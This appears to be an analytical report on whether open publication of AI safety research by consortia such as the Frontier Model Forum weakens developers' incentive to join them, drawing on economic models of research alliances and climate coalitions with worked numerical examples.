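# Open publication of AI safety research and the incentive to stay outside safety coalitions

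## What AI safety consortia produce and who stays outside

An AI safety consortium is a group of AI developers that jointly funds, conducts or exchanges research on making AI systems safe. Its members compete for customers and staff but face many of the same problems, such as how to tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon, or how to stop users from getting round its safeguards. Sharing the work spares each member from paying for all of it. If the members choose to publish their results, a developer that never joined can use them to make its own models safer. That developer then has less reason to join, because it already has much of what membership would have given it.

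The most prominent group of this kind is the Frontier Model Forum, a US non-profit with the tax status of a business association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024 (Frontier Model Forum, *Publications* page). Its executive director, Chris Meserole, named the same six companies as members in his written testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026 (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The Forum identifies good safety practice, supports research and shares information between companies, governments and academics. It concentrates on large-scale dangers, chiefly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

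The Frontier Model Forum is a small organisation funded by members' fees. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million for FY 2024 and $3 million for FY 2025. More money has gone through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund financed by the Forum's four founding companies and philanthropic donors. The Forum has managed the fund directly since June 2025, when the fund's first manager announced that it was winding down its own operations. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second.

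### Papers, test sets and confidential warnings

Economists call something a public good if nobody can be kept from using it and one person's use leaves no less for others. A paper on an open website comes close. One person's use of a club good also leaves no less for others, but its holders can exclude outsiders, as members of a private mailing list can. Safety research can be either, depending on whether the members share it openly, and a consortium usually produces some of both.

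Methods described in papers are the most open part of what safety consortia produce. For example, the Frontier Model Forum released a scheme in autumn 2026 for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are repeatable techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it covers, how easily an attacker could use it, and how easily someone could discover it. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, likened the scheme to CVSS, the scale security teams use to rank flaws in ordinary software. Any developer can read the scheme and apply it without telling the Forum.

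Tools, test sets and evaluation code are harder to classify as open or closed, because whoever holds them can choose who gets a copy. The biosecurity group SecureBio used money from the AI Safety Fund to build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions, many with original photographs and microscope images, that measures how well a model can help a person fix problems in laboratory work on viruses. The Frontier Model Forum says the test is open to safety teams, regulators and academics who work on biological risks from AI. That includes many people outside the six member companies, but not the general public. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which were still unreleased in December 2025 pending a review of whether publishing them would help an attacker.

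Members of the Frontier Model Forum keep confidential information on threats and weaknesses inside the group. If one member's staff find a jailbreak that might work on everyone's models, they can warn the others over a private channel that the members set up by agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page also lists signs of who is trying to break into developers' systems as something members may exchange. Secrecy is part of the value of this sharing, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers before anyone had fixed the fault.

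The leakage rate is the share of the members' pooled results that reaches outsiders, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). It is at or near 1 for the jailbreak rating scheme, is meant to be 0 for a live warning about an unrepaired weakness, and lies somewhere in between for the virology test. Economic models usually give a whole consortium a single rate. For AI that rate can only be rough, because results as different as a rating scheme and a warning can't be added on a common scale.

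Outsiders also differ in how much they can benefit from the research that reaches them. A firm needs staff, skills and equipment to use the research it reads, and economists call these its absorptive capacity. The jailbreak scheme is of little use to a company with nobody who can judge what a real attacker would do with a given piece of code. A large developer outside the Forum already has such people, so a published method may be worth nearly as much to it as to a member.

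### The decision to join

Free-riding means using what others paid for without sharing the cost. Whether a developer prefers it to membership comes down to a comparison. The developer joins if

*benefits that only members get > its share of the cost + the cost to it of what it must disclose.*

A few symbols show where publication enters. Let *V* be the value to the developer of everything the consortium's research yields, *L* the leakage rate, and *M* the value of whatever else membership brings, such as a say in drafting standards. Let *c* be the developer's share of the cost and *d* the harm it suffers by revealing things to its rivals. A member ends up with *V + M − c − d*. An outsider that can use whatever it reads gets *LV* and pays nothing. The developer therefore joins when

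*(1 − L)V + M > c + d.*

Publication raises *L*, and that shrinks the left-hand side while leaving the right-hand side as it was.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the research is worth 10 to a developer, the other benefits of membership are worth 1, the developer's share of the cost is 2 and the harm from disclosure is 3. If none of the research is published, membership brings benefits of 11 that the developer could not get outside, against 5 in cost and harm, so it joins. If half is published, those benefits fall to 6 and it still joins. If 80% is published, they fall to 3 and it does better outside. The decision changes at 60%. Low absorptive capacity raises that threshold. With 80% published, a developer able to use only half of what it read would gain 4 from outside, against a net 6 as a member, so it would join, provided that the other members' engineers helped it to use the rest.

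The formula assumes the pool is equally large whether or not this developer contributes, so it understates the gain from joining for a big company whose own research would add a lot to it. It also omits any benefit to members when an outsider becomes safer. It describes one firm's choice, whereas a consortium needs all its members' choices to be compatible. Economists call a coalition stable when no member gains by leaving and no outsider both wants to join and would be admitted. Raising the leakage rate can make a stable coalition unstable, and the size of this effect depends on assumptions stated in the formal models.

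Money is probably the least demanding of the Forum's terms. If six members split $3 million a year equally, each pays $500,000, which is very little for companies of this size. The conditions of entry may matter more. Under the criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a member must publicly acknowledge that frontier models (roughly, the most capable general-purpose ones) pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must show that it reviews the safety of its models throughout their life and that a review can delay or suspend a release. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to taking part in the Forum's activities and helping fund its safety work for at least three years. These conditions add little for a company that would have met most of them anyway, but they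 are a substantial burden on one that wants to release models without such reviews.

Reporting a weakness could also hurt a member, since it tells competitors where the member's product fails. But Meserole calls the sharing agreement voluntary, so a member can presumably limit this harm by disclosing less, though the other members would then learn less.

Publication also leaves some benefits of membership intact. Anyone may comment on the jailbreak scheme until 21 December 2026, but the Forum will review the comments in consultation with its members, and companies that expect to follow a standard have reason to want to help write it. This benefit may grow. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that those three Forum members hope to start a separate self-regulatory body by early 2027, which would set standards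 for testing models before release and for certifying outside auditors. If customers or governments came to rely on such standards, a role in setting them would be valuable even if every document were public.

### Outsiders by choice and outsiders never admitted

The inequality applies only to a developer that could join the Frontier Model Forum, and not every developer is eligible. Besides the safety record and the commitment to contribute, an applicant must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore trail the leaders by most of a year and still meet this requirement. The Forum deliberately chose a broad definition to bring in more companies that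 could contribute, but it still excludes most of the firms and laboratories that build AI systems.

Publication cannot weaken the incentive to join for a developer that the Forum would turn away, because that developer cannot choose to join. The members lose no partner by letting it read their work. But the developer might hire a safety team and set up release reviews in order to qualify later, and if it can get the research without doing so, it has less reason to make those changes.

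It is difficult to tell free-riders from outsiders who could not get in. The Forum's membership page lists the six members and the criteria, but not who has applied or been refused. None of the six is a Chinese company. A Chinese applicant would probably face obstacles unrelated to its safety record, since Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what security information they may share with one another under antitrust and export control law. Chinese developers therefore look more like outsiders who could not get in than like free-riders, though this is an inference from the legal setting, and there is no known case of a refusal.

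Other consortia don't have this ambiguity. MLCommons, which builds benchmarks and public datasets for the whole AI industry, has more than 125 members and accepts companies, researchers, non-profits, government bodies and individuals without discrimination, according to its *Our Members* page. Membership is free for academics, individuals and small startups. Anyone outside MLCommons has therefore either chosen not to join or never considered it.

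A developer that stays out of one group may still cooperate through another. On 27 July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which argues for open research and for regulation that favours open models. Its founding members include the developers SpaceXAI and Thinking Machines (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), neither of which belongs to the Forum. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, pointed out which companies were missing. An outsider may disagree with the Forum's members about what safety requires, in which case restricting access to the Forum's papers would do little to persuade it to join.

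Much of that disagreement concerns open-weight developers, which release a model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) for anyone to download, run and alter. These developers and the outsiders overlap only in part. A company can keep its parameters private and still be an outsider, and Meta has released open-weight models and has belonged to the Forum since 2024. Three Forum members, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter with Nvidia against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*.

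This difference affects what publication achieves. Once a model's parameters are public, its developer can no longer monitor how people use it or withdraw it, so a safety method helps only if it works inside the model and survives modification by others. Meserole told Congress about a related danger, that a developer can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, copying its abilities without its safeguards, and then release the copy openly for anyone to misuse. Consortium members have a stake in the safety of such models, whoever built them.

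Deciding whether to publish openly therefore means weighing the members a consortium loses against the improvement in safety outside it. The loss depends on how many developers that could join stay out because they can read the results for free, and on how much money, research and candour they would have contributed. Safety improves only if outsiders use what they read and their models become safer as a result.

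## Economic models of research alliances whose results leak to outsiders

The inequality in the previous section describes one developer's choice when everyone else's behaviour is fixed. But members who expect their results to leak may do less research, share less with one another, or become choosier about whom they admit. Each of these responses changes what an outsider would gain by joining. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s using models of research joint ventures, in which firms do research together while still competing for customers. The models deal mostly with research that makes a product cheaper to manufacture, and none is about AI.

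### From cooperating pairs to a choice of membership

Katz (1986), in *An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development*, found that an industry-wide research agreement tends to benefit society when the firms compete only weakly for customers, when research spills over between them even without an agreement, when they can share most of what they learn, and when they do basic research rather than product development. The large AI developers compete hard, which makes an agreement among them less likely to benefit society, though their safety research is often closer to basic research than to development.

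Katz and Ordover (1990) point out that when research leaks, so that one firm can use another's results without paying, the private incentive to invest tends to be too low. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, worked out when cooperation corrects this. In their model, each of two firms lowers its costs by its own research plus a fraction β of its rival's. A rival's research changes a firm's sales in proportion to 2β − 1, so it raises the firm's sales when β is above 0.5 and reduces them when β is below 0.5, because the rival then gains more from the research than the firm does. Two firms that set their research jointly take this effect into account, so they spend more than they would separately when β is above 0.5, and less when it is below.

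A model with only two firms, both cooperating, has no outsider. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) compared forms of cooperation across an industry. *Competing Research Joint Ventures* (Kamien and Zang, 1993) reports that prices were lowest and profits highest when all firms shared their results fully and coordinated their spending. But real alliances seldom include every firm. Combs (1986) reviewed 27 cooperative research agreements and found none that covered an entire industry.

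One reason a research alliance may leave out some firms is that its members don't want them. Poyago-Theotoky (1995), in *Equilibrium and Optimal Size of a Research Joint Venture in an Oligopoly*, finds that the alliance that forms is usually smaller than the best one, which includes all firms. "Best" here counts only firms' profits, not consumers' gains. A new member adds research and shares the cost, but it also gets the alliance's low production costs and becomes a stronger competitor. Beyond some size, the added competition outweighs the benefits, and existing members refuse further entrants. Heumesser (2008), in *Designing Research Coalition in Promoting GEOSS*, a review of this literature for a project on sharing Earth-observation data, explains that members become more willing to admit firms as leakage rises. Leaked results lower outsiders' costs anyway, so members have less to lose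 by admitting them.

Running a large alliance also costs money, which most of these models leave out. *Coordination Costs* (Falvey, Poyago-Theotoky and Teerasuwannajak, 2006) assumes that the cost of each member's research rises with the number of members. Under this assumption, the alliance that forms is smaller and further from the optimum. The paper quotes an interviewee from a US government-backed venture who found scheduling "a nightmare" because meetings had to be fixed a year ahead.

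### The leakage threshold

In all of this the firms outside are mostly firms that would like to get in. To find out when leakage makes them prefer to stay out, a model has to let firms choose both whether to join and how much to tell each other. Atallah (2000), in *Information Sharing and the Stability of Cooperation in Research Joint Ventures*, built one. It has a fixed number of identical firms selling the same product, and three stages:

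1. An alliance forms with *M* members, leaving *N* outsiders.
2. The members jointly choose how much research to do and what fraction *g* of it to share with each other. Each outsider chooses its own research.
3. Every firm, inside or out, sets its output independently.

Each unit of research a firm does lowers its unit cost by one dollar. A member also receives *g* times the research of every other member. An outsider receives *kg* times the research of all the members, where *k* is the leakage rate (*L* in the earlier inequality). Outsiders keep their own results to themselves, and if members share nothing with each other, nothing leaks to outsiders.

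Members can veto an entrant that would lower their profits. For an alliance to be stable, it must meet the two conditions given earlier, and its members must have nothing to gain by expelling someone.

For an alliance of a given size, the members share everything if the leakage rate is below a threshold and nothing if it is above:

*k*<sub>c</sub> = (*M* − 1)(*N* + 1) / (*MN*)

The formula follows from how these firms compete. With ten firms, cutting a firm's own cost by a dollar raises its sales ten times as much as a one-dollar cut at a single rival reduces them. Suppose six of the ten are members and each does one unit of research. Full sharing lowers each member's cost by a further 5 dollars, which adds 50 to its sales on this scale. The same cut at the five other members reduces its sales by 25. Each of the four outsiders receives 6*k*, which reduces them by another 24*k*. The net gain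 is 25 − 24*k*, which is positive when *k* is below 25/24, or about 1.04. Since *k* cannot exceed 1, six members always share, even if everything leaks.

With five members and five outsiders, the balance is 24 − 25*k*, where *k* is the leakage rate, so members stop sharing when *k* reaches 0.96. With two members and eight outsiders, they stop at 0.56. The threshold is never below one half, and it exceeds 1 when members outnumber outsiders by more than one. Members may share even when outsiders receive more from sharing than they do. With six members, this happens when *k* is above 0.83, because an outsider then receives a large part of the research of all six members, while each member receives all the research of only the other five.

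### Which alliances form among ten firms

Atallah then solved the membership stage for an industry of ten firms at leakage rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The social optimum here includes consumers' gains as well as profits.

| Leakage rate | Members in the stable alliance | Socially optimal number | Results shared among members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 6 | 8 or 9 | all |
| 0.4 | 6 | 9 | all |
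| 0.5 and 0.6 | 7 | 9 | all |
| 0.7 | 8 | 9 | all |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | 10 | 10 | all |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | none |

At leakage rates up to 0.7, the members keep the alliance small. A seventh firm would bring more research to an alliance of six, but it would stop being a high-cost rival. As leakage rises, outsiders' costs fall whether or not they join, so vetoing new firms protects the members less and they admit more of them. A larger alliance can also keep sharing research at leakage rates that would make a smaller one stop. At a rate of 0.6, for example, members gain from each addition up to the seventh firm but reject an eighth that would like to join.

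At leakage rates of 0.8 and 0.9, members don't block new firms and no member wants to leave. At a rate of 1, members would still welcome more firms, but outsiders refuse to join because they would receive everything the members share without contributing. Only two firms remain in the alliance. With eight outsiders, they are far above their threshold, so they coordinate their research spending but share no information with each other.

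The threshold applies to an alliance that already exists. Six firms in such an alliance would share information at full leakage, but they don't form one because staying out is more profitable. Solving the model at *k* = 1 with the demand and cost values from Atallah's simulation gives each of the six members a profit of about 7,412 and each of the four outsiders about 7,574. The outsiders have all the members' information and can also do research whose results stay private.

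If one member left, the remaining five would have a threshold of 0.96, so the sharing would end. The leaver would earn about 7,417, less than 0.1% more than it earned as a member. A very small benefit reserved for members would therefore be enough to keep all six in the group, provided each believed that its own departure would end the sharing.

### Research spending and free-riding

Wide membership does not mean more research. As leakage rises, each member spends less, because more of the benefit goes to competitors, and its profits fall or at best stay level. In the simulation, a member of the six-firm alliance does about 4.5 units of research when nothing leaks. A member of the ten-firm alliance at 0.8 or 0.9 does about 1.3. The research done by the whole industry drops from about 31 units to 13. (A sentence in Atallah's conclusion has members' spending rise under a moderate duty to publish,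 but this contradicts the paper's own propositions.)

Society is nonetheless best off at leakage rates of 0.8 and 0.9, where all ten firms use every unit of research. At zero leakage, four firms get none of the members' results. The model has the same tradeoff as a safety consortium, between producing more knowledge and spreading what exists, and with these numbers society gains more from spreading it.

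Outsiders respond to leakage in the opposite way to members. As leakage rises, their profits rise and they do more research. Atallah therefore doubts that free-riding fully explains their behavior. Even at zero leakage, when there is no leaked research to use, they spend less than members because research is worth less to a firm with no partners to learn from. At full leakage they spend more than the two members, who by then share no usable information.

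But the argument is about how much research outsiders do, not why they stay out. A firm that reads the members' results and also runs a busy laboratory still hasn't shared the members' costs. Its spending also rises for a reason specific to manufacturing. Leaked information lowers an outsider's costs, so it sells more, and each further cost reduction applies to more units. A developer that reads how to block one jailbreak does not obviously gain more from finding the next defence itself, and it may cancel the project that would have found the first.

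### How much members must keep for themselves

The simulation varied *k* in steps of 0.1, so it places the collapse of the ten-firm alliance only between 0.9 and 1. The model's equations give the exact point. Suppose one firm leaves and the other nine go on sharing, each doing *x* units of research. The leaver receives 9*kx* through leaks, which adds 90*kx* to its sales on the scale used above. Each of the nine members has costs 9*x* lower, which together reduces the leaver's sales by 81*x*. The gain and the loss cancel at *k* = 0.9, so the firm earns as much outside as it did inside. Above that rate, it earns more by leaving. At 0.95, with the simulation's values, the only stable alliance is again a pair that shares nothing.

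Ten firms will stay together if the members keep an advantage worth at least a tenth of the results. The minimum share is one divided by the number of firms, so an industry of six would need to reserve a sixth. Reserving much more also has a drawback, since members already turn applicants away at a leakage rate of 0.7.

A consortium could reserve such an advantage by giving members earlier access. Suppose a safety method is useful for two years and yields the same value each month. Members who receive it three months before publication have an eighth of its value to themselves, which puts the leakage rate at 0.875. That would be enough of an advantage for a consortium of ten firms. Manufacturers have often had a longer lead without planning for one. Atallah cites the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that information about a new product or process gets out about a year after its discovery,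 on average. A consortium could eventually publish everything and still give firms a reason to belong.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants both open publication and wide membership, but it depends on some model assumptions that fit AI safety badly.

### Several alliances at once

The model allows only one alliance, so a firm must join it or work alone. AI developers have other choices, such as the Open Secure AI Alliance. *Endogenous formation of research coalitions with spillovers* (Yi and Shin, 2000) lets firms sort themselves into any number of groups. It also assumes that results reach outsiders as fully as they reach members, which makes its model the closest of these to a consortium that publishes everything immediately.

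Joining such an alliance gives a firm no extra information. It only changes how much research the firm does, because members choose their research to benefit one another, and a larger alliance has more firms to benefit. A firm is best off in a small alliance, or alone, alongside a large one. Heumesser reports simulations for up to nine firms with leakage rates of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. In industries of five or more firms, an alliance of all firms was never an equilibrium. With six firms and full leakage, the largest stable alliance had four members.

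Yi and Shin compared two admission rules: open membership, under which anyone may enter any group, and exclusive membership, under which a group can refuse entrants. Exclusive membership supported larger alliances and more research. Under open membership, a member of the largest alliance can move to a smaller one and cut its research. When smaller groups can refuse it, the member can gain by leaving only if it does better alone. Even so, an alliance of the whole industry was rarely an equilibrium under either rule. In an earlier version of the study, *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers*, Yi (1998) suggested government subsidies for consortia doing basic research.

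The ranking of open and restricted membership reverses when the benefits stay with the members. In the model in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains* (Yi 1998), open membership leads to an alliance of the whole industry. Restricted membership typically doesn't, because members of a large venture want to keep their rivals' costs high. The best admission rule for a safety consortium may therefore depend on how much it publishes. Relaxing entry conditions could greatly enlarge a consortium that keeps most results private, but outside firms have little reason to join one that publishes nearly everything, however easy entry is.

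Members in these models also set their research budgets together. The Frontier Model Forum's members run their own safety research and pool only part of the work, so a closer match is the model in Greenlee's *Endogenous Formation of Competitive Research Sharing Joint Ventures* (2005), where partners share results but each pursues its own profit. Large alliances were again more profitable than small ones, and members preferred their rivals to be scattered. When membership was limited, at most three alliances formed over much of the range of leakage rates. In an earlier version of the paper, the industry split unevenly into two or three alliances. Sharing results in this way improved welfare when leakage was low, but when leakage was high, banning such alliances made society better off.

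Kamien and Zang found that splitting one research alliance into exactly two competing ones can, in some circumstances, lower prices, because the two compete on costs. Two safety consortia that duplicate each other's tests would probably bring no similar benefit unless competition between them improved the tests.

*Spillovers, Stable R&D Cooperations, and Social Welfare* (2008) compared several versions of the problem and found that the stable alliance size varied significantly with the kind and amount of leakage, the form of cooperation and the definition of stability, so the predicted sizes should not be read as forecasts. Across these versions, the alliance best for society was rarely stable.

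### Unequal firms and safety research

Treating firms as identical simplifies the models, but this simplification matters more for AI than for most industries. A study by Röller and colleagues, cited by Atallah, found that large firms may have reason to keep small ones out. Outsiders also differ in absorptive capacity, their ability to use others' research, so publication most weakens the incentive to join for the strongest outsiders, whose own research would have added most to the pool.

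The prediction that members share everything or nothing also seems too simple. Majewski, an economist at the US Justice Department, found that consortium members who compete directly in existing markets are more likely to outsource their joint research, and that many consortia seem to organise themselves to avoid spillovers. The Frontier Model Forum shares some things with everyone and others only among its members. Atallah would attribute partial sharing to the cost of exchanging information or to incompatible technologies. Another reason in AI is that some results would help attackers.

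The model's assumption that research cuts costs is the hardest to apply to AI safety. Members veto entrants and worry about leaks because a rival with lower costs takes their customers. Adopting a published safeguard does not lower a developer's costs, and extra testing may raise them and slow the developer down. If safety research has little effect on who wins customers, members have little reason to block anyone, which removes the cause of the rising part of the ten-firm result.

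A simple variant shows how much this matters. Suppose every unit of research a firm can use is worth the same to it, whoever did the work, and one firm's gain costs no other firm any sales. As before, the cost of research grows with the square of the amount, members share everything and set their research for their joint benefit, and outsiders' results stay private. Let the net gain of a firm working alone be 1. Each of *M* members does *M* times as much research as a lone firm would, and its net gain is *M*². A member that leaves gets 1 from its own research and 2*k*(*M* − 1)² from what the others leak. It stays if

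*k* ≤ (*M* + 1) / (2(*M* − 1)).

With ten firms, all ten join at leakage rates up to 0.6. The stable size falls to six at 0.7, four at 0.8, and three at 0.9 and 1. More leakage never enlarges the alliance in this version, because members were not excluding applicants at lower rates. To keep all ten firms in, members must reserve about 39% of the value for themselves, compared with 10% in the original model. In the two-year example, that means a head start of more than nine months, a long time for other developers to go without a safety method.

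AI developers probably fall between these cases. Safety has some effect on sales, since a business customer may prefer a model that is harder to misuse, and a published method can save a rival months of work. Whether a modest head start is enough depends on how strong the effect is, which none of these economic models measures.

Finally, a firm in these models gains from a competitor's improvement only by receiving that competitor's research. Members lose when outsiders benefit, or are indifferent in the variant. With AI, however, an accident with one developer's system could hurt the others, through direct damage or new restrictions on the whole industry, so members would want outsiders to read and use what they publish.

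## Models in which members gain when outsiders become safer

Because one developer's accident could harm the others, members have a reason to publish their safety research, but outsiders also have a second way to free-ride. When members make their own systems safer, an outsider faces less danger from those systems, even if it never sees the research.

Climate treaties pose the same problem. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost, every country shares the benefit, and clean technology can spread from the countries that develop it to the rest. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied which countries join such treaties. In their models, a member gains when an outsider pollutes less, which is one important way these models fit AI safety better than models of competing manufacturers do.

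### Why climate treaties stay small

The best-known result in this field is that stable treaties will have few members when each country would gain a lot from full cooperation. The economist Scott Barrett proved this in 1994, according to Nagashima and Dellink (2007) in *Technology Spillovers and Stability of International Climate Coalitions*.

To see how this happens with developers in place of countries, suppose each unit of safety effort is worth 1 to every developer, whoever puts it in, and that putting in *q* units costs a developer *q*²/2. A developer acting alone puts in 1 unit. Each member of a group of *n* also counts the benefit to the other members, so it puts in *n* units.

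In a group of four, each member makes 4 units of effort at a cost of 8. If one leaves, it makes 1 unit at a cost of 0.5, saving 7.5. The other three now have one fewer member to benefit, so they cut their effort to 3 units each. Total effort falls from 16 to 10, so the leaver loses 6 in benefits but still gains 1.5 overall. In a group of three, a member that left would save 4 and lose 4, so it has no reason to leave. The group stops at three members whether the industry has five developers or fifty.

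Nobody in this illustration publishes anything. Outsiders free-ride on the members' safer behaviour, so a consortium could keep all its research secret and still have trouble attracting members.

### Tying a treaty to research that only members receive

In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, Carraro and Siniscalco (1995) proposed combining an environmental treaty, which countries would be tempted to leave, with a joint research agreement that they would want to stay in. A country that left would still enjoy the cleaner environment, which is a public good, but would lose the research, which can be a club good shared only among members. In their model, this loss is enough to keep members from leaving.

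Later work tested how much it matters whether outsiders are excluded from the research. *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change* (Rubio, 2015) describes two earlier studies that made opposite assumptions. In a 1997 article by Carraro and Siniscalco, outsiders received none of the members' research, and in one numerical example every country joined. The article did not calculate how much the countries gained. In a 2006 article by Barrett, one agreement paid for research on a breakthrough technology that anybody could use, and another promoted its adoption. Membership could then be larger, but only when countries gained little from the agreement.

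Rubio's own model covers the cases in between. Members pool all their research, and a fraction γ of it leaks out. This γ is the leakage rate. The technology a country can use, *y*, is

*for a member: y = all members' research + γ × outsiders' research*

*for an outsider: y = its own research + γ × everyone else's research.*

Each unit of energy a country uses causes emissions of 1 − *y*. When *y* reaches 1, energy is completely clean and further research has no use. Countries first decide whether to join. Members then choose their research jointly, while each outsider chooses alone. Finally, every country decides for itself how much energy to use.

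Rubio finds that a treaty including every country is stable if emissions do enough damage to make a breakthrough worthwhile and leakage is not too high. In an example with ten countries and 5% leakage, only six join when each unit of emissions does damage of 0.002, but even full cooperation would have raised each country's net benefit by only about 0.2%. All ten join when the damage is 0.107 per unit, for a gain of 23%, and when it is 0.25, for a gain of 59%. Cooperation therefore succeeds where it is most valuable, which is the reverse of Barrett's pattern.

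A country that left the ten-member treaty at a damage of 0.107 would save about 0.04 in research costs. Without full access to the technology, it would go back to polluting and lose about 0.93 from the damage, all of it caused by its own emissions because the other nine would still emit nothing. A developer that lost access to a consortium's safety methods might be in a similar position if it suffered much of the harm from its own accidents.

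Rubio's analysis extends to nearly any leakage rate below 1, although the abstract requires that spillovers be "not very important". Higher leakage even lowers the level of damage at which everyone joins, because members stop doing research once their own energy is clean. A country that leaves gets only a fraction γ, the leakage rate, of the members' research and has to make up the difference itself. If damage is high enough for it to want fully clean energy, it must do 1/(1 + γ) of the research that a full treaty would need. With ten countries and 90% leakage, that is 53% of the total, compared with 10% as a member.

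This part of the result probably doesn't carry over to AI. It requires a point at which research has eliminated the danger and members can stop, and no such point is known for AI safety. It also requires a member that leaves to care enough about the harm to redo the missing research itself, but the outsiders that most worry a safety consortium would proceed without that research.

The assumption of a complete breakthrough also matters. Nagashima and Dellink studied technology that only makes emission cuts cheaper, using data on twelve world regions with different incomes, emissions and costs. They checked all 4,084 possible coalition structures under four assumptions about how technology spreads:

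| How technology spreads | Stable coalitions |
|---|---|
| It doesn't spread | 13 |
| All regions gain equally | 13 |
| Members also learn from each other | 14 |
| Outsiders also learn from members, at a fifth of the rate | 11 |

None of these coalitions had more than three members. When the researchers increased learning between members tenfold, the largest stable coalition had four. They had no good data on how fast technology spreads, so they treated the comparisons as more informative than the exact figures.

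Leakage did not drive members away in these simulations. Three coalitions became unstable when outsiders could learn from members, because other regions now wanted to join and the members were willing to admit them. In every coalition that remained stable, the world's total gain was higher with leakage, by at most half a percent. Free-riding on other regions' emission cuts had a much stronger effect than anything to do with technology.

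Tol, Lise and van der Zwaan (2000), in *Technology Diffusion and the Stability of Climate Coalitions*, reached a similar conclusion. They found that threatening to withhold technology deters free-riding, "but only a little bit", because a country loses little by going without the technology compared with what it saves by not cutting emissions. Rubio's review lists other simulations in which technology agreements increased membership, so the evidence from climate models is mixed.

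A small membership may matter less if the technology is good enough. Rubio also describes a 2014 model by Hoel and de Zeeuw in which research is a pure public good. A few countries can pay for it while the rest adopt the resulting technology without joining, and emissions still fall.

### Five developers and one safety method

A made-up example shows how this could work for AI. Five developers each add 4 points of catastrophe risk. A new safety method would cut this to 1 point for any developer that uses it. Developing the method costs 20, which the consortium's members split equally, and using it is free. Every developer loses 1 for each point of total risk. Without the method, total risk is 20 points, so each developer loses 20.

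The table gives the cost to each developer, counting both risk and payments.

| Members | Risk if only members get the method | Cost to a member | Cost to an outsider | Risk if published | Cost to a member | Cost to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 37 | 17 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 | 24 | 14 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 11 | 17.67 | 11 | 5 | 11.67 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
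| 5 | 5 | 9 | – | 5 | 9 | – |

Suppose first that only members get the method. Two members would bear 24 each, more than the 20 they bear without it, so they would not develop it. Three would bear 17.67 each, so they would develop it. If one of the three left, the other two would abandon the project and the one that left would be back at 20, so none leaves. A fourth developer bears 11 outside and would bear 13 inside, so it doesn't join. The consortium has three members and total risk is 11.

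Now suppose the members publish the method. A single developer would bear 25 if it paid for everything, so it would not start. Two would bear 15 each. If either left, the other would give up and each would again bear 20, so both stay. A third developer bears 5 outside the coalition and would bear 11.67 as a member, so it stays out. Two developers pay, all five use the method, and total risk is 5.

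Publication therefore shrinks the consortium by one member but cuts risk by more than half. Even the two developers that still pay are better off, with a cost of 15 each instead of 17.67. The combined cost to all five developers falls from 75 to 45, the same as if all five had joined.

Free-riding does no overall harm here because the method is a single project that either happens or doesn't. Once two developers have funded it, a third funder would change who pays but would not make anyone safer. Much safety research can instead shrink gradually, like the safety effort in the earlier illustration, so each lost member could mean less research.

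Publication is also less certain to benefit the paying members than to reduce risk. If the method cost 40 instead of 20, four developers would join under secrecy and three under publication. Publication would still reduce risk from 8 to 5, but each member's combined burden from cost and risk would rise from 18 to 18.33.

The result also depends on each member believing that the project would end if it left. A member that expected the others to carry on would leave under either secrecy or publication, but publication makes leaving more attractive. If the others did carry on, the member that left would bear 5 instead of 15 under publication, and 14 instead of 17.67 under secrecy.

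### When outsiders are also competitors

The example so far ignores competition for customers. Suppose each outsider that uses the published method for free takes sales worth *r* from each member. With two members and three outsiders, each member's total loss is now 15 + 3*r*. When *r* is above 0.89, this exceeds the 17.67 each member would lose under secrecy, so publication leaves the members worse off, although it still lowers total risk.

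The comparison reverses again when *r* rises above 1.67. Two members would then bear more than 20 each, so they would need a third to share the cost before developing a method they had to publish. With three members and two outsiders, each member bears 11.67 + 2*r*, which is less than 17.67 until *r* reaches 3.

These figures compare policies that the consortium announces before anyone joins. The members' interests change once they have the method. Suppose three developers have built it under a policy of secrecy. If they let one outsider use it, each member faces 3 points less risk and loses *r* in sales, so the members gain by sharing whenever *r* is below 3. A developer that foresees this will not believe the policy of secrecy, and it can stay out and wait for the members to share the method.

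To recruit members by promising exclusive research, a consortium would therefore have to commit in advance to keeping it from outsiders, for example through a contract that lets any member block publication. Tol and colleagues found that, in climate treaties, withholding technology likewise deterred free-riding only if it was automatic for countries that stayed out. They also found that a country that withholds technology from another often hurts itself if the other retaliates in kind.

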